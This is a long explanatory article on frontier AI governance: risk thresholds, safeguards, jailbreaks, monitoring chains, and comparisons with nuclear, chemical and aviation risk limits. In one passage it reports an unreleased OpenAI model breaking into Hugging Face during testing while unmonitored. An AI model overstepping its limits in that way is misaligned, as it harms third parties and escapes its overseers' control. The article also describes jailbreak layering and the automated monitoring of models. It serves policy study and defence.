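# When an AI model's risk passes an acceptable level: what developers and governments can do

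## From a warning signal to an order: the basic ideas and the parties involved

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They power products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which people use to write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Developers, the companies that train these models and control their release, also run automated monitoring that raises alarms. Some alarms are false, but others point to real misuse or to a model doing things its developer never allowed. It is an open problem in AI governance what should happen after an alarm and who has the authority to insist on it. The problem became a practical one in June 2026, when a US government order took two models offline.

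*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The word "could" matters because a rule that required proof of danger would come too late to govern the model's release. Since nobody can reliably measure danger in advance, the paper suggests using the amount of computation that goes into training as a stand-in, and offers a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which perhaps no model had reached in 2023. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a legislative proposal published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, sets the threshold at 10²⁵ and adds a test of company size: more than $500 million in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion spent on AI research and development. These are rough proxies, because better data or better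 algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less computation.

### How a model reaches its users

In pre-training, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the model a large amount of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the model's errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence up to December 2025 by more than 100 independent experts. Post-training then refines the model by rewarding useful answers and penalising harmful ones. Finally, the developer connects the model to other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so there are few enough developers for a government to identify them all.

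If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run this open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it. A developer can instead serve the model over the internet, keeping the weights on computers it owns or rents. Because every request and answer passes through those computers, the developer can swap in a retrained version overnight, add a filter, block one customer or stop answering altogether. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that the models in the June order were turned off on 12 June and on again on 1 July.

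That control matters because nobody knows everything a model can do when it is released. Users keep finding new ways to get more out of it. Anderljung and colleagues note that simply asking a model to reason step by step made it markedly better at solving problems. New tools and further training can also make a model more capable, so one that passed its tests in March may be more dangerous in September.

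### The harms at issue

Current policy on frontier models mostly concerns four kinds of serious harm. Anthropic's proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, names all four, as does the essay of the same title that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published alongside it.

- Cyberattack: a model that finds software flaws at scale helps defenders to repair them and attackers to break into hospitals or the power grid.
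- Biological and chemical weapons: a model could give people with modest training the expert guidance they would otherwise lack.
- Loss of control: a model could act outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it.
- Automated AI research: models that do AI research themselves could make the other three dangers grow faster.

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill drafted in the US House of Representatives, sets the threshold for serious harm at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

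The evidence for the four dangers is uneven. Criminals and state-backed groups already use AI in real cyberattacks. On biological weapons, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. This is weaker evidence than a test showing that they did. For dangers that depend on future abilities, the evidence up to the end of 2025 came mainly from laboratory studies, modelling and theory.

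### Safeguards, and the promises around them

A safeguard is any measure that makes harm from a model less likely or less severe. Examples include post-training that teaches the model to decline dangerous requests, account bans, and protection of the model's weights against theft. Another example is a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones.

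Jailbreaks are ways of prompting a model to give help that its developer meant to withhold. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which extract some information in specific circumstances, from universal ones, which open up a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently prevent them all. It therefore layers safeguards so that a jailbreak is either narrow or very hard to find, monitors for the ones that succeed, and keeps customer data for 30 days so that staff can investigate. Anthropic was contesting an order when it wrote this and had a strong incentive to play down a single jailbreak, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that users can still sometimes obtain harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. If some jailbreaks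 always succeed, finding one is weak evidence of how large the danger is. Decision-makers also need to know how often attackers succeed and what they obtain.

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a policy on which risks they test for and how they respond as a model's abilities grow. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests models, found that twelve companies had one. Nine of the twelve had capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards or stop. Anthropic, for example, set one at the point where a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use weapons of mass destruction. Nine frameworks set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. The companies wrote these frameworks and can change them, although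 the EU and some US states now turn parts of them into legal duties.

### Who can see what, and who can act

Developers have the most information about their models. They hold the training data, their own test results, the history of problems during development and, for models they host, users' conversations. They also have the most precise controls, which can restrict a single account or type of request.

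Most developers train and serve their models on computers rented from a handful of cloud hosts, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Hosts measure use precisely because they bill for it, and they can cut a customer off in real time, much as a bank freezes an account, as Curl and Rozenshtein point out in *Mapping AI Policy* (2026). Encryption and confidentiality policies make it harder for hosts to read a customer's work, but governments could require them to look further and disclose more, according to the legal article *Compute Monitoring*. Relying on hosts for enforcement is also awkward because Amazon and Google develop their own models, so a host may be its customer's competitor.

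Independent evaluators, such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, are outside bodies that test models or check a developer's safety claims. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, under agreements that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes as voluntary. Evaluators bring expertise and some independence from the developer's commercial interests, but they see only what the developer agrees to show them, and a bad result does not by itself stop a release.

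A regulator is a public body with legal authority over developers. It learns mainly what the law requires developers to report. Its options depend on whether it has intervention power, the legal authority to make a developer change, restrict, suspend or withdraw a model, or stop training one. Many legal powers fall short of that. For example, California's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own safety framework for up to $1 million, a small amount compared with the cost of a training run.

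Security agencies have information about attackers that companies lack. On 2 June 2026, a presidential order directed two of them, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, to work with the Treasury on a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber abilities. According to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, by the law firm McDermott, this process is also to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Keeping the process classified protects sources but makes it hard for a developer to contest a finding.

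Courts act last and see only what the parties present. They can still undo earlier decisions. Federal judges, for example, have blocked laws on election deepfakes in Hawaii and California.

### One alarm, from hazard to review

Responding to a danger involves six elements, in order: a *hazard*, something that can cause harm; an *indicator*, a measurable signal used as a proxy for the hazard's size; a *threshold*, the value of the indicator that calls for attention; a *decision* by somebody; an *action* on the model or its users; and a *review* of whether the action was right. An invented case shows how much can go wrong between one element and the next.

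Suppose a developer's model has fifty million users, and criminals begin using it to break into hospital networks. The developer's testers, an evaluator, or a security agency that knew what the criminals were after might have foreseen this hazard. If nobody did, nobody built a way to detect it, and the other five links do not exist.

In this case, safety classifiers flag suspicious conversations, and staff read them and confirm the ones in which the model gave real help with a break-in. They confirm 4 on Monday, 11 on Wednesday and 26 on Friday. Only the developer can produce this count, since the cloud host would not notice 26 conversations among millions. But the count depends on how much the staff read. If the developer tripled its team of readers on Tuesday, much of the rise might come from the extra reading. Undercounting is a worse error. If an attacker's jailbreak also evades the classifier,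 the conversation is never counted, so the count can fall while the danger grows.

The developer's safety framework sets the threshold at 20 confirmed cases a day, and Friday's count of 26 exceeded it. A legislature or regulator could have set the threshold instead, but any count gives every case the same weight, however serious. Twenty-six people who got help with flaws that any search engine would have found may matter less than one person who shut down an intensive care unit on Tuesday, when the count was far below 20.

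The decision falls to the developer's executives on a Friday evening. They have paying customers and perhaps a rival launching next week, and they could easily delay the decision by asking for another weekend of data. A regulator with the power to intervene could decide for them, but it probably does not know about the 26 cases unless the law requires the developer to report them. Officials can also intervene too readily, by acting on a second-hand account of one alarming conversation.

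The developer can ban the 26 accounts, but some of the same people will return under new names. It can make the classifier stricter, but that will also block hospital security staff doing their jobs; Anthropic concedes that many users found the safeguards on Fable 5 too broad. It can also stop the model from running code, or switch it off for all fifty million users. The cloud host can only switch the model off, by cutting off the computers it runs on. If the developer had published the model's weights, none of these steps would affect copies already downloaded.

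The next step is to review whether the response worked, for example whether break-ins fell or only the recorded number did. An evaluator or regulator with access to the records could check this, and a court could decide whether an order was lawful. This step is the easiest to leave out, since a company can close its own case and a government can act without giving the company a hearing. LawAI, a legal research institute, criticizes existing US legal powers because legislators did not design them for frontier AI and they offer the affected company no due process.

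A real chain of this kind can run much faster. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one for the training and testing of the company's strongest models. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If a critical security boundary has likely been breached, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The burden of proof falls on continuing the work, the reverse of that Friday evening, but OpenAI staff fill every role in the process.

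### Information on one side, authority on the other

The basic difficulty is that the developer, which holds the data and can switch the model off, also has a product to sell. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this is a problem even for well-meaning companies, because much of the harm from a model falls on people who are not its customers, and a developer that delays a release for more testing can lose ground to one that does not. Commercial interest does not always prevail; OpenAI paused part of its own training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, at what it calls great cost. But outsiders learned of the pause from OpenAI, and they cannot count the times a developer saw similar warning signs and carried on.

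A government can legitimately decide on behalf of people who never agreed to the risk, but it has little of the data, and being told about a model does not make up for that. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), US officials had heard several times about the planned release of Fable 5 without objecting, and were moved to act by calls from Amazon and at least five other companies. Amodei agrees that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, but still wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release based on tests by a qualified third party.

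Anderljung and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, concluded in 2023 that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, and that regulators would need both visibility into development and the power to enforce standards. Giving both to one office creates a risk of political abuse. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that officials with broad authority to cut off computing power could use it against companies the governing party dislikes, and Amodei asks for protection against political favouritism in the same passage where he asks for the power to block.

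## How much risk is acceptable, and who should decide

An official with the power to block a model still needs to know how much risk justifies blocking it. Almost any useful model adds some small chance of helping someone do harm, so a society that lets companies train such models has already accepted some risk. It has mostly not said how much risk it will accept, or who decides.

### The parts of a risk limit

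Safety engineers use "risk" for the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Risk tolerance is the level of risk that a decision-maker will accept. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), that decision-maker is society, and the tolerance covers all the risk it will accept from AI systems together. A risk threshold turns the tolerance into a stated limit. Its simplest form is:

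P(harm of at least S in a year) ≤ p

A regulator can limit risk by setting a severity S, in deaths or dollars, and the highest probability p allowed for an event at least that severe. If S is 1,000 deaths and p is 1 in 1,000, a developer may go ahead only while the estimated chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people in the coming year is at most 1 in 1,000. A regulator can also set several pairs, with a smaller p for each larger S.

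The formula depends on several choices it doesn't state, which Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) discuss in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A one-year period suits company planning, but it would miss a biological weapon, which may take several years to develop. US nuclear regulators count people within one mile of a plant for one limit and within 50 miles for another, but a model served over the internet can contribute to harm anywhere. Someone also has to decide which causes of harm count. Koessler and colleagues suggest one possible rule, which would include people hurt by criminals who used the model and exclude workers who lose their jobs to it.

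Separate limits for different hazards add up. US regulators of rocket launches once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards: debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same as the earlier limits combined. A developer that sets separate limits for cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control has likewise accepted a total risk of roughly the sum of the three.

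Risks also add up across companies. Suppose a regulator allows each of ten developers a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1% a year, and about 9.5% over a decade, even if every developer keeps to its limit. If the risks are positively correlated, for instance because one jailbreak works on several models, the chance of at least one catastrophe is lower, but the chance of several together is higher. To hold the whole sector to 1 in 1,000 a year, the regulator would have to limit each of the ten developers to about 1 in 10,000, and lower that limit if an eleventh entered.

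### Total risk and added risk

Criminals attacked hospitals before they had AI, so part of the risk would exist without any model. For harms like these, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the marginal risk, which is the increase a model causes. They want that increase measured in absolute terms rather than as a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

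Suppose a new model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people from 1.0% to 1.1%. The model adds one expected death a year, raising expected deaths from 10 to 11. These figures are averages over many possible years, nearly all with no such attack and a few with one that kills 1,000 people.

Marginal risk depends on the baseline, and developers do not agree on one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists comparisons with human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. A baseline that moves with each release can hide a large total increase in risk. If ten releases in a row each add 0.1 percentage points, the yearly chance in the example doubles from 1.0% to 2.0%, though no single release adds more than the first. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a "boiling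 frog" dynamic. Koessler and colleagues point out that when competitors are the baseline, each company can behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

A baseline with a fixed date prevents most of this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian law and the EU's code for AI developers, uses one for biological and chemical threats. It compares the help a novice gets from a model with the help that tools available in 2021 could give. A fixed baseline still covers only one model at a time, so a regulator would also need to limit the sector's total risk.

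### The arguments over stating a number

Koessler and colleagues argue for risk thresholds mainly because most of the harm falls on people who are not the developer's customers. A risk threshold limits the harm to those people directly, while limits on computing power or on a model's abilities use proxies that may restrict harmless models. They conclude that a company that respects the threshold takes only risks that society accepts. This assumes that somebody has set the threshold where society wants it and, much less plausibly, that the company's estimate of its own risk is about right.

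Koessler and colleagues also argue that a company that has just finished an expensive model has strong reasons to find its risk acceptable, whatever the estimate. A limit fixed beforehand makes that harder and obliges the company to act on a worrying estimate. Measuring different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, helps a company spend its safety budget consistently, though they concede that estimates alone would achieve this. Finally, a regulator that sets the permitted risk can leave the choice of safeguards to the developer, so its rules do not go out of date as the technology changes. But the regulator then has to check the developer's estimates, and perhaps make its own, which takes a lot of expertise.

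The strongest argument against thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. A good estimate requires either a long record of incidents or a sound understanding of how failures happen, and neither exists for frontier AI. Estimates therefore rely on expert judgment, which is least reliable for rare and very large events. Developers and governments also each hold only some of the facts needed to make an estimate.

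Thresholds also give companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues propose that regulators verify the estimates, or that companies bring in outside assessors and split each scenario into stages. For a biological attack, different assessors would judge how much a model helps with each stage: coming up with the idea, acquiring the material, producing more of it, formulating it and releasing it. No single assessor could control the result, but a bias they all shared would still affect it. If the final estimate is the product of five probabilities and every assessor guesses half the true value, the result is 32 times too low.

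Another objection is that AI models, like electricity, are a general-purpose technology with endless consequences, and their makers cannot answer for all of them. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts face the same difficulty, since the law does not hold people responsible for everything they help to cause. A regulator can restrict the threshold to large single events for which no downstream company could be held responsible instead of the developer. This answers the objection but leaves out harm that builds up in small amounts.

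The last objection is moral. To set p, somebody has to decide how much to spend to save a life, how much future generations count and how cautious to be when the facts are unclear, and people disagree about all of these. The reply is that companies already make these decisions, without writing them down, whenever they release a model.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. A company would first choose its risk thresholds, then model how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and use both to help set its capability thresholds. Everyday decisions would rest mainly on the capability thresholds. Crossing a risk threshold might oblige the company to tell its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. But the company could keep a capability threshold even when risk estimates suggest that it permits too much risk, if it had good reasons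 to doubt those estimates. This is sensible advice for a regulator that can examine the evidence, but it allows a company deciding alone to return to the motivated reasoning that thresholds were supposed to prevent, because there will nearly always be a good reason to doubt an estimate.

Later work has made more progress on estimating risk than on deciding how much to accept. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues complained that companies mostly asked whether a model could cause a disaster and ignored how likely one was. OpenAI now promises in its framework to estimate both the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Ziosi and colleagues cite several new methods for modelling scenarios step by step, but find that developers still mostly use a model's abilities as a proxy for risk and often neglect outside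 factors such as the threat from attackers.

Developers still have not defined an acceptable level of risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* found no developer that stated its tolerance as a probability and a severity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company 4% on setting a risk tolerance, because its framework promised "acceptable" risk without defining it. OpenAI also names no probability. It decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", but it treats the threshold as crossed when it cannot rule that out.

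### Limits for reactors, chemical plants and aircraft

Regulators in older industries have had to set numerical limits on risk. According to Koessler and colleagues, some looked at risks that people accept in daily life, such as driving. The US nuclear regulator compared nuclear power with coal. A few weighed costs against benefits, but most seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries.

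| Limit set by | Harm | Highest accepted likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Aviation Administration | A failure that stops an aircraft from flying and landing safely | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour |
| UK nuclear regulator | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year; "broadly acceptable" below 1 in 1 million |
| UK Health and Safety Executive | An accident that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 a year |
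| Dutch nuclear regulator | An accident that kills 1,000 people | 1 in 1 billion a year |

The figure for accidents that kill 50 or more people comes from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), in which Britain's Health and Safety Executive explains how it makes decisions. Koessler and colleagues report the other limits.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sorts risks into three regions. Above the upper limit, an operator must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost. Below the lower limit, following up-to-date good practice is enough. Between the two limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, reduces this rule to two questions for the operator: what more could I do, and why have I not done it? The operator can justify leaving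 out a measure only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

HSE's guidance puts the value of preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices, and gives ten times the benefit as a possible upper limit on what an operator must spend. Suppose a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a 1,000-death attack from 1.1% to 1.0%, which prevents one expected death a year. Under these figures, a developer would have to pay up to about £16.5 million a year for it. That is a modest sum for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model. The limit depends on the estimate of how much the safeguard reduces the risk. If the real reduction were a full percentage point, the limit would be about £165 million a year. HSE considers higher values appropriate for risks that people especially dread.

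For accidents that kill many people at once, regulators use an F-N curve, which gives the highest tolerable yearly frequency F of accidents that kill at least N people. HSE's guidance assumes a slope of −1 on logarithmic axes, so an accident ten times as deadly has to be ten times as rare. Since HSE's limit for 50 deaths is 1 in 5,000 a year, its limit for 500 deaths is 1 in 50,000. The Dutch nuclear limit falls faster, from 1 in 100,000 a year for 10 deaths to 1 in 10 million for 100 and 1 in 1 billion for 1,000, which reflects an extra aversion to large accidents.

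The slope would matter a great deal for AI because the worst cases people worry about are so large. For an event that kills a million people, far beyond what either limit was meant for, the British line would allow a yearly chance of 1 in 100 million and the Dutch line 1 in a million billion.

There is no standard figure for acceptable risk that an AI regulator could adopt. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable under British limits on transporting dangerous substances, while the threshold under Swiss limits for fixed installations is 1 in 1 billion. British regulators also apply different limits to different industries. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, published by the UK nuclear regulator ONR, explains that people accept some hazards more readily than others.

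Public concern can also lead governments to regulate activities whose measured risk is low. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began to license companies that run adventure activities for young people. The historical death rate was low, and the government normally reserved licensing for hazards like explosives and nuclear plants. But the public expected a very high standard of care from people who take children canoeing, and HSE treats such expectations as a legitimate reason to regulate.

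### Why the numbers do not carry over to AI

Engineers calculate whether an aircraft meets aviation's risk limit from the failure rates of its parts and the backups that take over when a part fails. They don't confirm the limit by observing a billion hours of flight, which would take a single plane about 114,000 years of continuous flying. A frontier model has no parts with known failure rates, so its developer cannot make the same calculation.

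A good safety record would not help much either. To show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 years of operation without one, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Ten developers pooling their records would still need 300 years, and none of them could change its models during that time. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, says that areas such as emergency response have no accident record from which to derive an acceptable failure rate, and no agreement on what that rate should be.

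Attackers make a model's risk harder to estimate and reduce because, unlike accidental causes of failure such as corrosion, they search for the weaknesses that inspectors missed. When one of them finds a jailbreak and publishes it, the chance of failure jumps for every copy of the model on the same day. A risk estimate therefore holds only while attackers know no more than they did when it was made. Backup safeguards also provide less protection against attackers. Two safeguards that each fail one time in a hundred fail together one time in ten thousand only if the failures are independent, and an attacker who has read about both will work on getting past both.

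HSE's procedures carry over to frontier AI better than its numbers do. HSE expects operators to follow good practice whatever their risk estimates show. It asks for stricter measures as uncertainty grows, especially where harm would be irreversible, and it sometimes gives more weight to how bad an outcome would be than to how likely it is. ALARP also puts the burden of explanation on the company. These procedures don't require a precise probability, but they do require an independent idea of good practice, and frontier AI developers have largely set the practice themselves.

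### The line at 50 deaths or $1 billion

US lawmakers instead specify how severe the harm must be but leave its probability open. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that New York's RAISE Act uses an identical definition. The federal FRONTIER Act and OpenAI's framework use the same figures. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft federal bill does too.

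The death threshold in SB 53 fell from more than 100 to more than 50 while the bill was going through the legislature, according to a California Assembly analysis from mid-2025 and a later analysis for the California Legislature. The $1 billion threshold stayed the same. Lowering the death threshold widened the definition, but legislators were also narrowing the bill to satisfy its opponents. They dropped independent audits and added exemptions, according to another California Assembly analysis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, calls the thresholds a compromise between worried people who wanted them lower and an industry that wanted them higher, which fits this history better than the idea that legislators calculated how much harm was acceptable.

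In the formula above, these laws specify S but replace p with the word "material". HSE also uses 50 deaths, but its limit specifies a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. Under the US definition, one lawyer could argue that a 1-in-100 chance is material and another that 1 in 100,000 is. This vagueness matters little in SB 53, which mainly requires developers to explain how they assess and manage such risks. It would matter much more in a law that let the government block a model only when the risk was material.

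The line also excludes some serious harms. A model almost certain to help kill 40 people in one attack, and injure nobody else, would fall below it. A model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of contributing to 1,000 deaths could fall above it, although that is only one expected death. A thousand separate incidents with one death each would not count, because the harm must come from a single incident. The definition also leaves out harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form.

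The threshold became notorious in October 2026, when Politico published Anthropic's draft bill. Johnstone (2026), in *Anthropic Would Kill 50 Humans To Roll Out The Next AI Model*, read it as showing the value that AI companies place on human life. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported complaints that the bill let technology firms dictate acceptable body counts. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the threshold came directly from California law, did not free companies from liability or limit the government's other tools, and probably needed re-evaluation.

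The criticism that the bill puts a price on lives is mostly mistaken. Its figures of $1 billion and 50 people are alternatives, and nothing in the bill trades one for the other, so dividing them to get $20 million a person doesn't show what the bill takes a life to be worth. The government could also act before anybody died, because the threshold concerns predicted harm. Putting a price on safety is also normal in public policy. In 2001, HSE valued the prevention of a death at about £1 million. Such a figure is used to decide how much to spend on making many people slightly safer, and HSE explained that it was not the value of a real person's life.

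Civic Shout makes a better complaint in its petition *Tell Congress*, asking why regulators should have to predict a catastrophe of that size before they can prevent a smaller one. Cimino's reply does not answer this. California uses the threshold to decide which risks a developer must plan for and disclose, while the draft bill would use it to decide when the government may block a model. A threshold that is reasonable for the first purpose can be far too high for the second. Mowshowitz also thinks complaints about the level are valid, and that the balance of power has shifted since the original compromise.

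### Who should set the level

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) lets the developers that sign it set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Commitment 4, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires them to write down those criteria, judge each model by them, and decide on that basis whether to go on developing, selling or using it. For each risk, a developer normally defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and may also add estimates of risk.

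OpenAI's framework, for example, has three tiers each for cyberattack, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. OpenAI also promises to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that justification. A regulator can check the tiers and the documentation, which also make it harder for the company to move its limit quietly after a disappointing test. But another developer could sign the same code and accept much more risk.

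Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to set risk thresholds. A regulator has a better claim than a company to decide for the people at risk, and less to gain from a high limit. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* points to aviation, where a public agency, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failure. *Bounding the Black Box* argues that neither engineers nor self-certifying companies can settle the acceptable failure rate, and that no major jurisdiction has yet set one for AI. It calls for organised public deliberation, after which standards bodies would turn the result into technical rules.

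A regulator knows less than the developer, but deciding how much risk is acceptable takes different knowledge from estimating the risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces this distinction to the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, who held that it involves both scientific and public policy questions.

Britain separated estimating risk from deciding how much to accept when it set limits on hazardous substances in workplace air, as HSE described the system in 2001. A scientific committee first looked for a level of exposure at which the risk would be minimal. If the committee could not identify such a level, or if industry could not reasonably keep to it, a second committee, which included employers and employees, weighed the health risk against the cost of reducing it. The proposed limit then went to public consultation before a national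 commission approved it. An AI regulator could divide the work similarly, with developers and independent evaluators estimating the risk and a public body choosing how much to accept.

That would take years, and developers release new models every few months. In the meantime, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that developers set a tolerance themselves, consult the public and seek guidance from regulators where they can. A published figure would probably be wrong at first, but regulators could use it to add up the risk across companies. Outsiders could also dispute it, which they can't do if the risk is only described as "acceptable".

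## Turning an acceptable level of risk into something measurable

A developer's staff could not check whether a model stays within a risk tolerance, even a published one, because no test measures a model's chance of causing a catastrophe. That chance depends on who uses the model, what money and equipment they have, and how well their targets defend themselves. Anyone who sets a practical limit has to choose among proxies that developers can measure, such as the computation used in training, the tasks a model completes and the share of attacks its safeguards block.

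### Four kinds of threshold

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, compares thresholds for compute, capability and outcomes. Developers can also set thresholds for how well their safeguards work.

| Threshold | What it measures | When the developer knows | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | Before training starts | Better algorithms reach the same ability with fewer operations |
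| Capability | Tasks the model can do | After testing | Testers miss abilities, or the model outgrows the tests |
| Outcome | Whether the model would make a specified disaster possible | After testing against a written scenario | Nobody wrote down the disaster that happens |
| Safeguard | Share of attacks blocked | After testers have attacked the safeguards | Real attackers try something the testers did not |

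Compute thresholds appeal to lawmakers because a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before it starts. But the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, gives an example in which algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in 2026. A model with that ability trained in 2023 would have counted as a frontier model under the threshold Anderljung and colleagues suggested that year, but one trained in 2026 would fall below even the lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations in Anthropic's legislative proposal.

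Lawmakers could keep lowering the training compute threshold, but each cut would make the law cover more harmless models. Training compute also doesn't reflect improvements that need no training, such as better prompting. The Frontier Model Forum recommends using compute only as a first filter, and Anthropic concedes in its proposal that the law may eventually need a threshold based on capabilities.

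According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has suggested another early measure called perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. OpenAI wants developers to use it alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a shared limit. Perplexity should stay useful longer than a count of operations because it improves with better algorithms as well as with more computation. But OpenAI has not proposed an exact limit, and a model's skill at predicting text is a poor guide to any particular danger.

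Most safety frameworks use capability thresholds, which measure the danger more directly. But a test shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do. Anthropic (2026) reports that some of its early evaluations left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers. Developers who underestimate a model can also leave its safeguards switched off. During testing in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because the company had underestimated its abilities.

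Tests can also become too easy. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's risk assessment, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability have saturated. Once models complete nearly every task, the scores no longer show how far past the threshold a model is.

To set an outcome threshold, the developer instead starts by listing the disasters it must prevent. It then writes scenarios in which someone uses the model to cause them, and tests whether the model could "uniquely enable" any of these disasters. This approach keeps attention on real harm and avoids restricting abilities that are mostly useful. But if two rival models give the same help, neither uniquely enables the disaster, and both developers could conclude that they had stayed within the limit.

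### From a tolerance to a pair of indicators

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by the non-profit SaferAI, describes how to derive measurable thresholds from a risk tolerance. The developer first states the tolerance as a probability and a severity. If severity is hard to quantify, the developer can describe a harmful event and set a probability for it instead. SaferAI's example is a chance of at most 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If used as an actual limit, this would be much laxer than the limits for nuclear reactors and aircraft.

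The developer then works out how the harm could happen. It collects known dangers from the research literature and asks testers to look for new ones without working from a fixed list. It breaks each scenario into steps and estimates how likely each step is. Nuclear engineers do this with event trees, which follow a failure forward to its possible consequences, and fault trees, which trace an accident back to its possible causes.

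Most such estimates for AI rest on expert judgment, so SaferAI suggests asking experts about specific tasks. For example, a panel could decide which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. SaferAI calls these tasks a key risk indicator. Unlike an ordinary benchmark score, a score on them is tied to an agreed estimate of real-world risk, though the experts' estimate may be wrong.

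Finally, the developer pairs each threshold on a risk indicator with a threshold on a key control indicator, which measures how well a safeguard works. If the model's score reaches the risk threshold, the safeguards must reach the control threshold. Any two of the risk tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determine the third. If the developer cannot make the safeguards strong enough, it must pause development until it can.

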